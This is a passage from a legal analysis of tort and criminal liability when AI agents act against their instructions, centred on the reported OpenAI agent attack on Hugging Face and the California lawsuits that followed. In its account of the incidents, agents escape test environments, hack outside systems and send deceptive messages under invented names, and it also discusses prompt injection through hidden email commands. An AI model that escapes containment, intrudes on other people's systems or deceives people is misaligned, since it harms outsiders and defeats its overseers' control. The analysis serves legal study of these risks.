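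The claimant still has to prove a breach, although the conclusion, read alone, sounds close to strict liability with a single defence. The travel company that adopts the read-only password can foresee the remaining 5% of incidents, but it is not negligent when one of them happens. A&O Shearman also picks out a more cautious passage, in which the taskforce accepts that, unless courts develop the existing law, they may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy. Greater autonomy seems to make the need for precautions more obvious, but it also seems to make it harder to prove which precaution would have worked.

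Courts judge a defendant by what it should have known as well as by what it knew. If a developer skips an ordinary test to keep the results out of evidence, its resulting ignorance is itself a sign of carelessness. Juries may be harsher. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may regard unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

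### California v. OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face could become the first major test of these ideas. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

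The state answers the "rogue" account by arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, and during testing it removed safeguards that it keeps on released models. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources.

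This is the reasoning in *Hughes*, because it concerns the kind of attack rather than how the agents organised it. Saying that a company "ignored" the signs is a different accusation from saying that it "missed" them, but either could support a negligence claim, since a company that missed the signs may have been careless in not looking.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This gap is better evidence that OpenAI misled the public than that it could foresee the July attack. The state's stronger evidence of foreseeability is that OpenAI had trouble with its internal software store in June and early July and then restarted the tests.

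The state also says that OpenAI broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of these was the continuous monitoring promised in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Breaking an internal policy is not automatically negligent, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. But having the policy makes it hard for the company to argue that nobody had thought of the precaution.

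Neither of the state's claims is for negligence, so the court might never rule on foreseeability in the way a private lawsuit would require. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and false promises about safety could breach it even if the attack was unforeseeable. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. One attack on one company fits that definition poorly, which is presumably why the complaint describes a danger to any computer connected to the internet. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. If the judge follows that decision, the nuisance claim will depend largely on what OpenAI knew before July.

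According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) and Xinhua, Bonta wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants the defendants to return money improperly obtained, surrender profits, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties could be trivial. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting every misleading statement to a customer would produce a much larger sum. The orders could cost OpenAI more, because a judge could require it to change how it tests models. Hugging Face would probably receive nothing from this suit because OpenAI did not take its money, so it would have to bring its own claim.

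In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents whose behaviour does not match its instructions or goals. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22 (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*).

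The point about other labs is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could hurt OpenAI as a defence. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly have been unaware of it. Following common practice also doesn't prove that a company was careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A court could accept that this is usual practice and still find it inadequate.

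### Defective products in American law

Product liability is largely strict, so it depends mainly on whether the product was defective, not on whether the company was careless. American courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the whole product line is unsafe. When an AI agent disobeys, the claimant will normally have to argue a design defect, even though the developer intended the agent to obey. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so the copy that disobeyed is usually identical to the copies that behaved.

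Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. With most software, a claimant would have to propose a hypothetical alternative, but Anthropic had already trained one for Mythos 5, an unreleased, less usable version trained to accept failure. A claimant would still have to show that this version would probably have behaved better in the incident and that the reduced risk justified its lower usability.

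California gives claimants more help. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The first test would appeal to someone who typed "change nothing" and lost a database, but the developer will answer that it warns everyone that its models make mistakes, and that ordinary users now expect some. The second test probably helps claimants more, because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has the training records.

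Sometimes a claimant can prove a defect without showing what was wrong with the design. If a new car's steering fails on a straight road, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody has found the faulty part. The *Restatement* allows this inference when the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a claim over a Toyota's sudden acceleration go to a jury on this basis, although the experts had not identified the precise software fault.

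An agent's transcript can satisfy the second half of that test by ruling out the other likely causes, if it shows that the instructions were clear, the tools worked and the agent had read no planted text. The first half is harder to satisfy, because a developer can argue that no one yet knows how to train a model that always obeys, so an occasional lapse reflects the current state of the technology rather than a defect. That argument would be more convincing if the developer's models all lapsed equally often, but Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary that Mythos 5 tried to cross in most runs.

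It is also unclear how far AI counts as a product. Products were traditionally physical objects, and courts have often treated software as a service or as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that the state's lawsuit also treats ChatGPT as a product. Even if those claims succeed, American product liability mostly covers injury and property damage, so a company with a purely financial loss faces the same difficulty as in negligence.

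English law on defective products is narrower still. According to Freshfields, the taskforce thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will apply mainly where AI is part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether the Act should cover software.

### The EU's new directive

In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and includes software in the definition of a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, recital 13 in the directive's explanatory preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Older products stay under the old law, but if an update or continued learning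 substantially changes a product, the preamble treats the changed version as new.

A product is defective under article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The preamble goes further than any American or English authority on machines that act against instructions, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under that principle, a developer cannot avoid liability by saying that it never intended the act.

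Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 keeps that defence but makes an exception for software. If the manufacturer can still send out updates, the product remains within its control, and the manufacturer is liable for defects caused by its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Most AI agents run on the supplier's own computers or update themselves, so the defence will rarely help their makers.

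Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the risk with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was on the market or under their control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the particular company knew. Researchers have published detailed accounts of agents crossing their limits, so a developer could use this defence only for a quite new kind of behaviour. Member states may also remove this defence.

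The directive's rules on proof may matter most. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must also make certain presumptions. Chambers' *Defective by Design* summarises the first three.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
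|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

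The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The last one seems designed for trained models, because the preamble says a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove. The first would matter in a dispute like California's, where the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information and redacted messages. A manufacturer that responded that way to a court order under the directive would risk a presumption that its product was defective.

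But the directive would not help Hugging Face. Only natural persons (human beings) can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally. A family could therefore claim if an assistant agent deleted its photographs, but a company could not claim for deleted customer records. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, so a consumer whose agent makes a foolish purchase has no claim either. The OpenAI model behind most of the July attack would also have fallen outside the directive because it was still in testing and had not been placed on the market.

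A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, was supposed to help with such claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have left national rules on fault in place but made courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so a hacked company in Europe now depends on national law, which varies a good deal. In France, for example, the keeper of a thing is liable for the damage it causes even if nobody proves fault, though lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing.

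The summer's incidents have revived the argument over liability rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation, about the gaps the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Parliament divided over bringing the rules back. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

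### When an outsider interfered

Suppose instead that the agent wiped the records because somebody had hidden a command in an email. The victim can sue the attacker, but attackers are usually anonymous, so the victim will also want to sue the operator. The operator will argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the operator's conduct and the loss.

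American courts generally reject that argument when the risk of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves room keys on an unattended desk cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022. An operator that lets an agent read strangers' emails and also make payments has created the risk that a stranger will email the agent and ask for money. The operator is in a better position if the attacker used a new method against a well-protected system, although in that case the operator was probably not careless.

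The English taskforce is more lenient towards developers here. It compares a developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals misuse knives but is not generally liable for stabbings, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce would make exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous or where the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for an exception to apply. The taskforce also considers it "not impossible", but likely to be rare, that a developer would be liable for creating a "source of danger" by building a model it knows to be capable of certain harms without suitable safeguards.

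A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, because misuse of an advanced model could do far more widespread damage. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a company owed a duty of care to a worker killed while breaking up a ship in Bangladesh. The company had sold the ship for scrap, knowing how dangerous the yards there were. A developer who releases a model knowing that criminals are using similar ones to hack into hospitals is arguably closer to that company than to a knife maker.

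Under the English position, a developer is likely to be liable for an AI system's foreseeable autonomous act but unlikely to be liable for an outsider's misuse. Oddly, this means the developer is better off proving that someone hacked the system than arguing that the system acted on its own. Developers therefore have a reason to look hard for planted text, and claimants have a reason to demand the full transcript. Prompt injection has features of both categories. The attacker supplied the instruction, but the attack worked because the model could not distinguish its operator's instructions from an outsider's, which is more like a product defect than the misuse of a sound product.

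Under the EU directive, a third party's involvement makes much less difference. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim under article 13. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the attacker. A court may reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for instance by refusing to install an update that would have fixed the weakness.

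### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under negligence law, the victim bears the loss when everyone took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, suggests that AI companies and users should ask whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. One alternative already in American law is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

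In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, proposes strict liability for advanced AI. Developers themselves say that their models are increasingly good at breaking into systems and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so Porcaro concludes that some of the risk to digital infrastructure cannot be removed. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciding what careful AI research looks like, and it would stop companies passing the cost of accidents on to strangers. A hosting provider and a model's user might each be liable for the whole loss.

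Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a related argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the developer failed to take a specific precaution, but rarely whether it should have trained or released the system at all. A developer who had to pay for all the harm would have to consider that question too. Weil also worries about disasters too large for any company to pay for, so he would allow punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. Under that proposal, OpenAI might have to pay more than the cost of the modest damage at Hugging Face.

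Existing strict liability doctrine fits AI agents poorly in some respects. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. The second requirement is hard to meet for ordinary agents, which businesses now run every day, but not for tests in which a developer removes a model's safeguards and asks it to hack. In England, *Rylands v Fletcher* protects only people with an interest in land, so it does not cover an agent that escapes from a test environment.

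The requirement that reasonable care not be enough is harder to meet in the OpenAI incident, which Porcaro calls "a perfect example", because ordinary care would probably have prevented it. OpenAI could have isolated the tests properly, watched the traffic and taken June's warning seriously, and California's whole case is that it did not. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful handling would have prevented the leak. A judge could apply the same reasoning to the July incident. A better example for Porcaro would be an agent that disobeys after its operator has done everything reasonable, as in the 5% of incidents that the travel company's new password would not stop.

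Another objection is that strict liability could ruin small operators over harms they had no way of preventing. A florist who connects a ready-made agent to the shop's email can do little to make the model safer, whereas a large developer can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers. Limiting strict liability to developers, and to operators who remove safeguards or give agents hacking tools, would meet most of that concern. It would also bring the rule closer to the one for dynamite, because those companies know they are handling something dangerous. Developers may still reply that society gains more from AI than they can charge for, so making them pay for every harm would discourage useful work. That argument better supports subsidising the useful work than leaving third parties to bear the losses.

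*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced models to be liable for the models' misuse. A policy that relies on lawsuits works only if victims can win them, and at present a company that has lost money but no physical property because of someone else's agent would struggle to win in negligence or product liability.

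## What happens when the wrong requires knowledge or intent?

A hacked company that cannot recover its financial losses in negligence could try suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The CFAA lets victims sue for losses that negligence law tends to leave out, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, the cost of restoring data, and revenue lost while a service is down. But it targets people who mean to get into a computer. When an AI agent breaks into a computer against its instructions, perhaps no human meant that to happen, and the agent cannot be a defendant.

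Most serious crimes raise the same difficulty because they require a mental element. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes several levels. People act purposely when they want the result, and knowingly when they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless when they see a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway, and negligent when they fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. Negligence is enough for most civil claims over accidents but for few serious crimes.

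Mukherjee and Chang note that an AI system can carry out the physical part of a crime, such as getting into a protected computer, but argue that it cannot have a guilty mind. Prosecuting the company instead does not solve the problem, because a company's intentions come from its people. In *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court let prosecutors attribute an employee's crime to the employer, but this approach still requires a guilty employee.

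Some civil wrongs also have a mental element. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent only if the person making it knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 sent messages to a software maintainer under invented names. If a human had written those messages and the maintainer had lost money by believing them, the writer would have been liable for deceit. AISI's staff did not know about the messages, so on ordinary principles nobody committed deceit.

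Prosecutors faced with an autonomous machine tend to charge the nearest human whose state of mind they can prove. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Mukherjee and Chang recount, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver's job was to watch the road, but an AI agent that runs overnight may have nobody assigned to watch it.

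### What the American statute requires

The CFAA covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Its main provisions treat getting into the computer separately from what happens afterwards.

| Provision of 18 U.S.C. § 1030 | Mental element for getting in | Mental element for the result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation or beyond it | None |
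| (a)(4), computer fraud | Knowing access without authorisation or beyond it | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A), sending harmful code | No access needed, but the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C), other damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None |

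Congress was therefore willing to punish accidental damage, but only when the person who caused it had accessed the computer on purpose. In 1986 it changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the provision on obtaining information, and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish people who had gained access by mistake or through carelessness.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. They look for guidance in two earlier decisions.

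In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a self-copying program in 1988 to expose weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, so he had it check whether each computer was already running a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by falsely reporting that one was, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would check, and the copies crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. The statute then in force required prosecutors to prove that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended any damage.

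In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued over a software update that Porsche had sent to customers' cars remotely, causing damage it had not intended. A federal judge in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether Porsche was liable.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the statute could apply whether one blames "rogue AI" or "human hubris". The two decisions don't support so broad a conclusion. Morris wrote his program to enter computers where he had no account, and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars, though neither expected the consequences. When an agent breaks into a stranger's system against its instructions, the entry itself is unexpected. *Morris* would be a much closer precedent if Morris had written a program to tidy his own files and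 it had spread to other people's machines by itself.

The decisions would help more against an operator if it deliberately sent an agent into someone else's computer without permission, perhaps only to look around, and the agent then deleted files it had been told to leave alone. The ban on deletion would not protect the operator under (a)(5)(C), because that provision requires no mental state regarding the damage.

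### Whether switching off safeguards is enough

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company could be reckless if it disables a highly capable model's safeguards, gives it hacking tasks and leaves it some connection to the outside world. This is a plausible account of recklessness, because staff who remove a filter designed to prevent hacking presumably know why it was there. OpenAI also had a warning from the trouble with its internal software store.

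But under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is the mental element only for the damage. The prosecutor must first prove that somebody intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The agents' own apparent purpose does not meet this requirement, because "whoever" in the statute does not include machines.

OpenAI intended its agents to break into practice targets, which it had every right to attack. A prosecutor might argue that this intention extends to the computers outside the test, since criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another. A man who shoots at one person and kills another, for example, is guilty of murder. But OpenAI was more like an archer at a range whose arrow flies over the wall and hits a passer-by. The archer may have been careless, even reckless, but did not intend to shoot anyone.

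Suppose the staff know that an agent breaks into an outsider's system in one test run out of 1,000, and they start 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. That looks like practical certainty, which often counts as intention in civil law. However, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would normally limit the certainty test to cases where the defendant knows that a particular person, or a small group, will be harmed. A company putting up a large building may be almost certain that some worker will get hurt, but it does not injure that worker intentionally. The argument for intention would be strongest against a developer whose earlier tests had repeatedly led to attacks on the same outside company.

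Suing under section 1030(g) raises the same problem, because the victim has to prove a violation of the same provisions. In most cases the victim must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which would be easy after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the subsection expressly rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A company that can prove only that a developer built or trained its model carelessly must therefore sue for negligence instead.

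Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, has made prosecutions more likely by directing the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. It has not made those cases easier to win, because prosecutors must still prove the same knowledge or intent, and only Congress can change that requirement.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, along with the risks they considered and the containment they relied on. Such a record can show that the company thought a risk was small and had good reason to. It can also prove that the company saw the risk, which is half of what recklessness requires. Similarly, a ban on attacking outsiders is evidence against intention but can help prove recklessness.

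### The British statute

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they use a computer with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI had that intent and suggests the law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system.

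The intent need not concern any particular computer. A developer who told an agent to break into whatever it could find would commit the offence even without knowing which computers it would break into. But a developer who told it to stay inside the test would lack the required intent.

Recklessness is enough for some other offences under the Act. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts done while reckless about whether they will impair a computer, and section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for instance to the economy or the environment. Both sections also cover causing someone or something else to do the act. These offences fit the OpenAI incident better than section 1 does, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. Staff who start a test on their own company's computers correctly believe that they are authorised to do so.

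But if staff saw agents attacking an outside company and deliberately kept the test running, a prosecutor could argue that from then on they were knowingly causing unauthorised acts. AISI stopped its tests soon after it noticed the unusual traffic, so such a charge would be very hard to bring. The gap that Mishcon de Reya describes therefore mainly concerns people who don't know what their agents are doing, including some who could easily have found out.

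### *LASST v. OpenAI*

A California case may test what "knowing" means for a company whose AI agents break into computer systems. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. It appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to CNBC, as reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

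LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's anti-hacking law. It is broader than the CFAA because it covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer, so the defendant does not have to access the computer personally or act with the purpose of accessing it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data and introduced a "computer contaminant", meaning harmful code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

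Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly under section 502, so LASST used the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private claims over a business practice that breaks some other law. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that the group had acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not. LASST must show that the practice cost it money or property. It says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, as long as the organisation had not spent it on the lawsuit.

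Knowledge is the harder part. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST's evidence of what the agents knew is their written reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If employees had written those words, their knowledge would normally count as the company's. But American law treats a program as a tool, so to accept LASST's argument, a judge would have to decide both that a model can know something and that its knowledge counts as its developer's.

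LASST uses a timeline to support its claim about what the staff knew. According to the timeline, agents had used a flaw in OpenAI's internal software store to reach the internet by May 26, well before they took control of the store in June. OpenAI then replaced the store and resumed testing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the accusation as failing to rein in agents that OpenAI "knew were running amok".

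This shows that staff knew something was wrong, but not that they knew about a break-in at Hugging Face. Whitmer is also one of the lawyers behind a November lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin, Harrow and Whitmer, 2026), filed in that case, states that OpenAI did not discover the July incident until days after it happened, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote that sentence.

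Wilful blindness may therefore be LASST's best argument. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid learning of it. Recklessness is not enough. A California court might not apply exactly the same test, but replacing the compromised store looks more like an inadequate repair than an effort to avoid the truth. Any emails in which staff decided not to check where the agents' traffic was going would be much stronger evidence, and LASST could request them if the case reaches discovery.

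AB 316 does not fill this gap. LASST has to prove knowledge as part of the wrong, so OpenAI can dispute that knowledge without blaming the agents' autonomy.

LASST wants court orders rather than damages. It asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It also asks for an order against unlawful or unfair business practices, including ones that threaten serious harm to the public. The word "knowingly" weakens the main order. If OpenAI's staff did not know about the July attack, it would not have breached the order even if the order had been in force. An order to isolate tests and have people watch the traffic would do more to prevent another attack.

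OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026. California's own lawsuit against OpenAI avoids part of the difficulty. Boone reports that the state alleges the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. Staff are far more likely to have known which safeguards they left out than what 700 agents were doing on a particular night.

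### The AI as an instrument

Criminal law already has a doctrine for people who commit crimes through others who don't understand what they are doing. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the baby was not poisoned in the way she had planned. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another to do a criminal act.

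In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law professor, applied this doctrine to machines as the first of his three models of liability. The AI takes the place of the child, and the programmer or user who meant the crime to happen is guilty. The prosecutor must prove that person's intention as well as the act. Someone who tells an agent to steal a competitor's files is guilty even if the agent does it in a way nobody expected.

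The model does not apply if the operator sincerely forbade the act, and Hallevy accepts that it does not suit a system that commits an offence on its own initiative. It may apply if the ban was a sham. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to obtain a rival's private price list by morning and adds "do nothing illegal", knowing that the agent can get the list only by breaking in. A jury could find that the manager intended the break-in and added the ban only to have it on record.

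### The natural and probable consequence

Hallevy's second model covers programmers and users who did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it. In one of his examples, which resembles the events of 2026, a programmer writes security software to detect threats from the internet, and the software calculates that the best method is to enter suspicious websites and destroy whatever it classifies as dangerous. In another, an automatic pilot kills the human pilot for trying to abort the mission.

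The prosecutor must prove that a reasonable programmer or user would have foreseen that particular kind of offence as a natural and probable consequence of the system's work. An operator's instruction not to commit the offence is therefore not a complete defence, though it would matter more if the operator had enforced it with controls that usually worked.

A defendant's liability depends on whether they were already committing a crime. Hallevy imagines someone who programs a robot to rob a bank, and the robot kills a person during the robbery. He would treat the programmer as if the killing had been intentional, as some legal systems treat an accomplice in a robbery. A defendant with no criminal plan is only negligent, and is guilty only if the law punishes negligence for that offence.

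This second branch does not cover computer intrusion, because neither the CFAA nor the Computer Misuse Act punishes negligent access. OpenAI was running a lawful test, so the robbery branch would not apply to it either. Courts and legislatures have been narrowing the doctrine even for people with criminal plans. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending it. California restricted the doctrine for murder in 2018.

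Hallevy's remaining model would convict the AI itself if it did the act and met a functional definition of knowledge or intention. He defines knowledge roughly as taking in facts and understanding them, and intention as having a purpose. The prosecutor would not need to prove anything about a human, and the operator's ban would count against the AI because it had received the ban and acted anyway. The model requires a legislature to make AI systems legal persons, and it depends on whether they have intentions in any relevant sense. Convicting the AI also would not compensate the victim or give developers guidance on what to do differently. Hallevy would allow humans to be prosecuted as well.

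### Judging the conduct instead of the mind

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the opposite assumption, that current AI systems have no intentions. They worry that companies could escape liability by using AI for work in which a court would examine a human employee's state of mind. They propose objective standards, which the law already uses in many areas. Under these standards, a court can ask what a reasonable person would have done, or treat an actor as intending the natural results of an act, without looking for actual intent.

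Objective standards place duties on the people and companies that design and deploy the system. In defamation, for example, an American public figure normally has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but a language model's developer may never have heard of the person. Under an objective standard, the claimant could instead show that the developer failed to take reasonable steps to stop the model from generating libels.

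In a hacking case, the claimant would have to prove that the agent did something that would count as intentional intrusion if a human had done it. Under the reasonableness version, the claimant would also have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate. Forbidding the agent to hack would be one of those precautions. If a court instead treated the agent as intending the intrusion and attributed that intent to the company, the ban would make no difference.

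The approach makes good sense for compensation but is much less suitable for prison sentences, because it turns a crime of intent into something close to a crime of carelessness. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a jury convicted a man for violent Facebook posts about his estranged wife and others after being told that it was enough if a reasonable person would see the posts as threats. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because that standard did not require him to have been aware of any wrongdoing. American courts are therefore unlikely to read an objective standard into the CFAA. Congress could add one, preferably for civil claims only.

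### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang want to keep the human mental element but prove it with evidence from the AI system. Their method, Operational Agency, treats three features of the system as clues to the state of mind or carelessness of the people behind it, without making the system a legal person.

To establish intent, a court would look at the goals people built into the system, including the reward and examples chosen for training. Mukherjee and Chang regard a reward for getting round copyright protection as direct evidence of intent to infringe. A goal such as maximising users' engagement whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence. Courts already infer a company's purpose from its policies, which are often less precise than a training reward.

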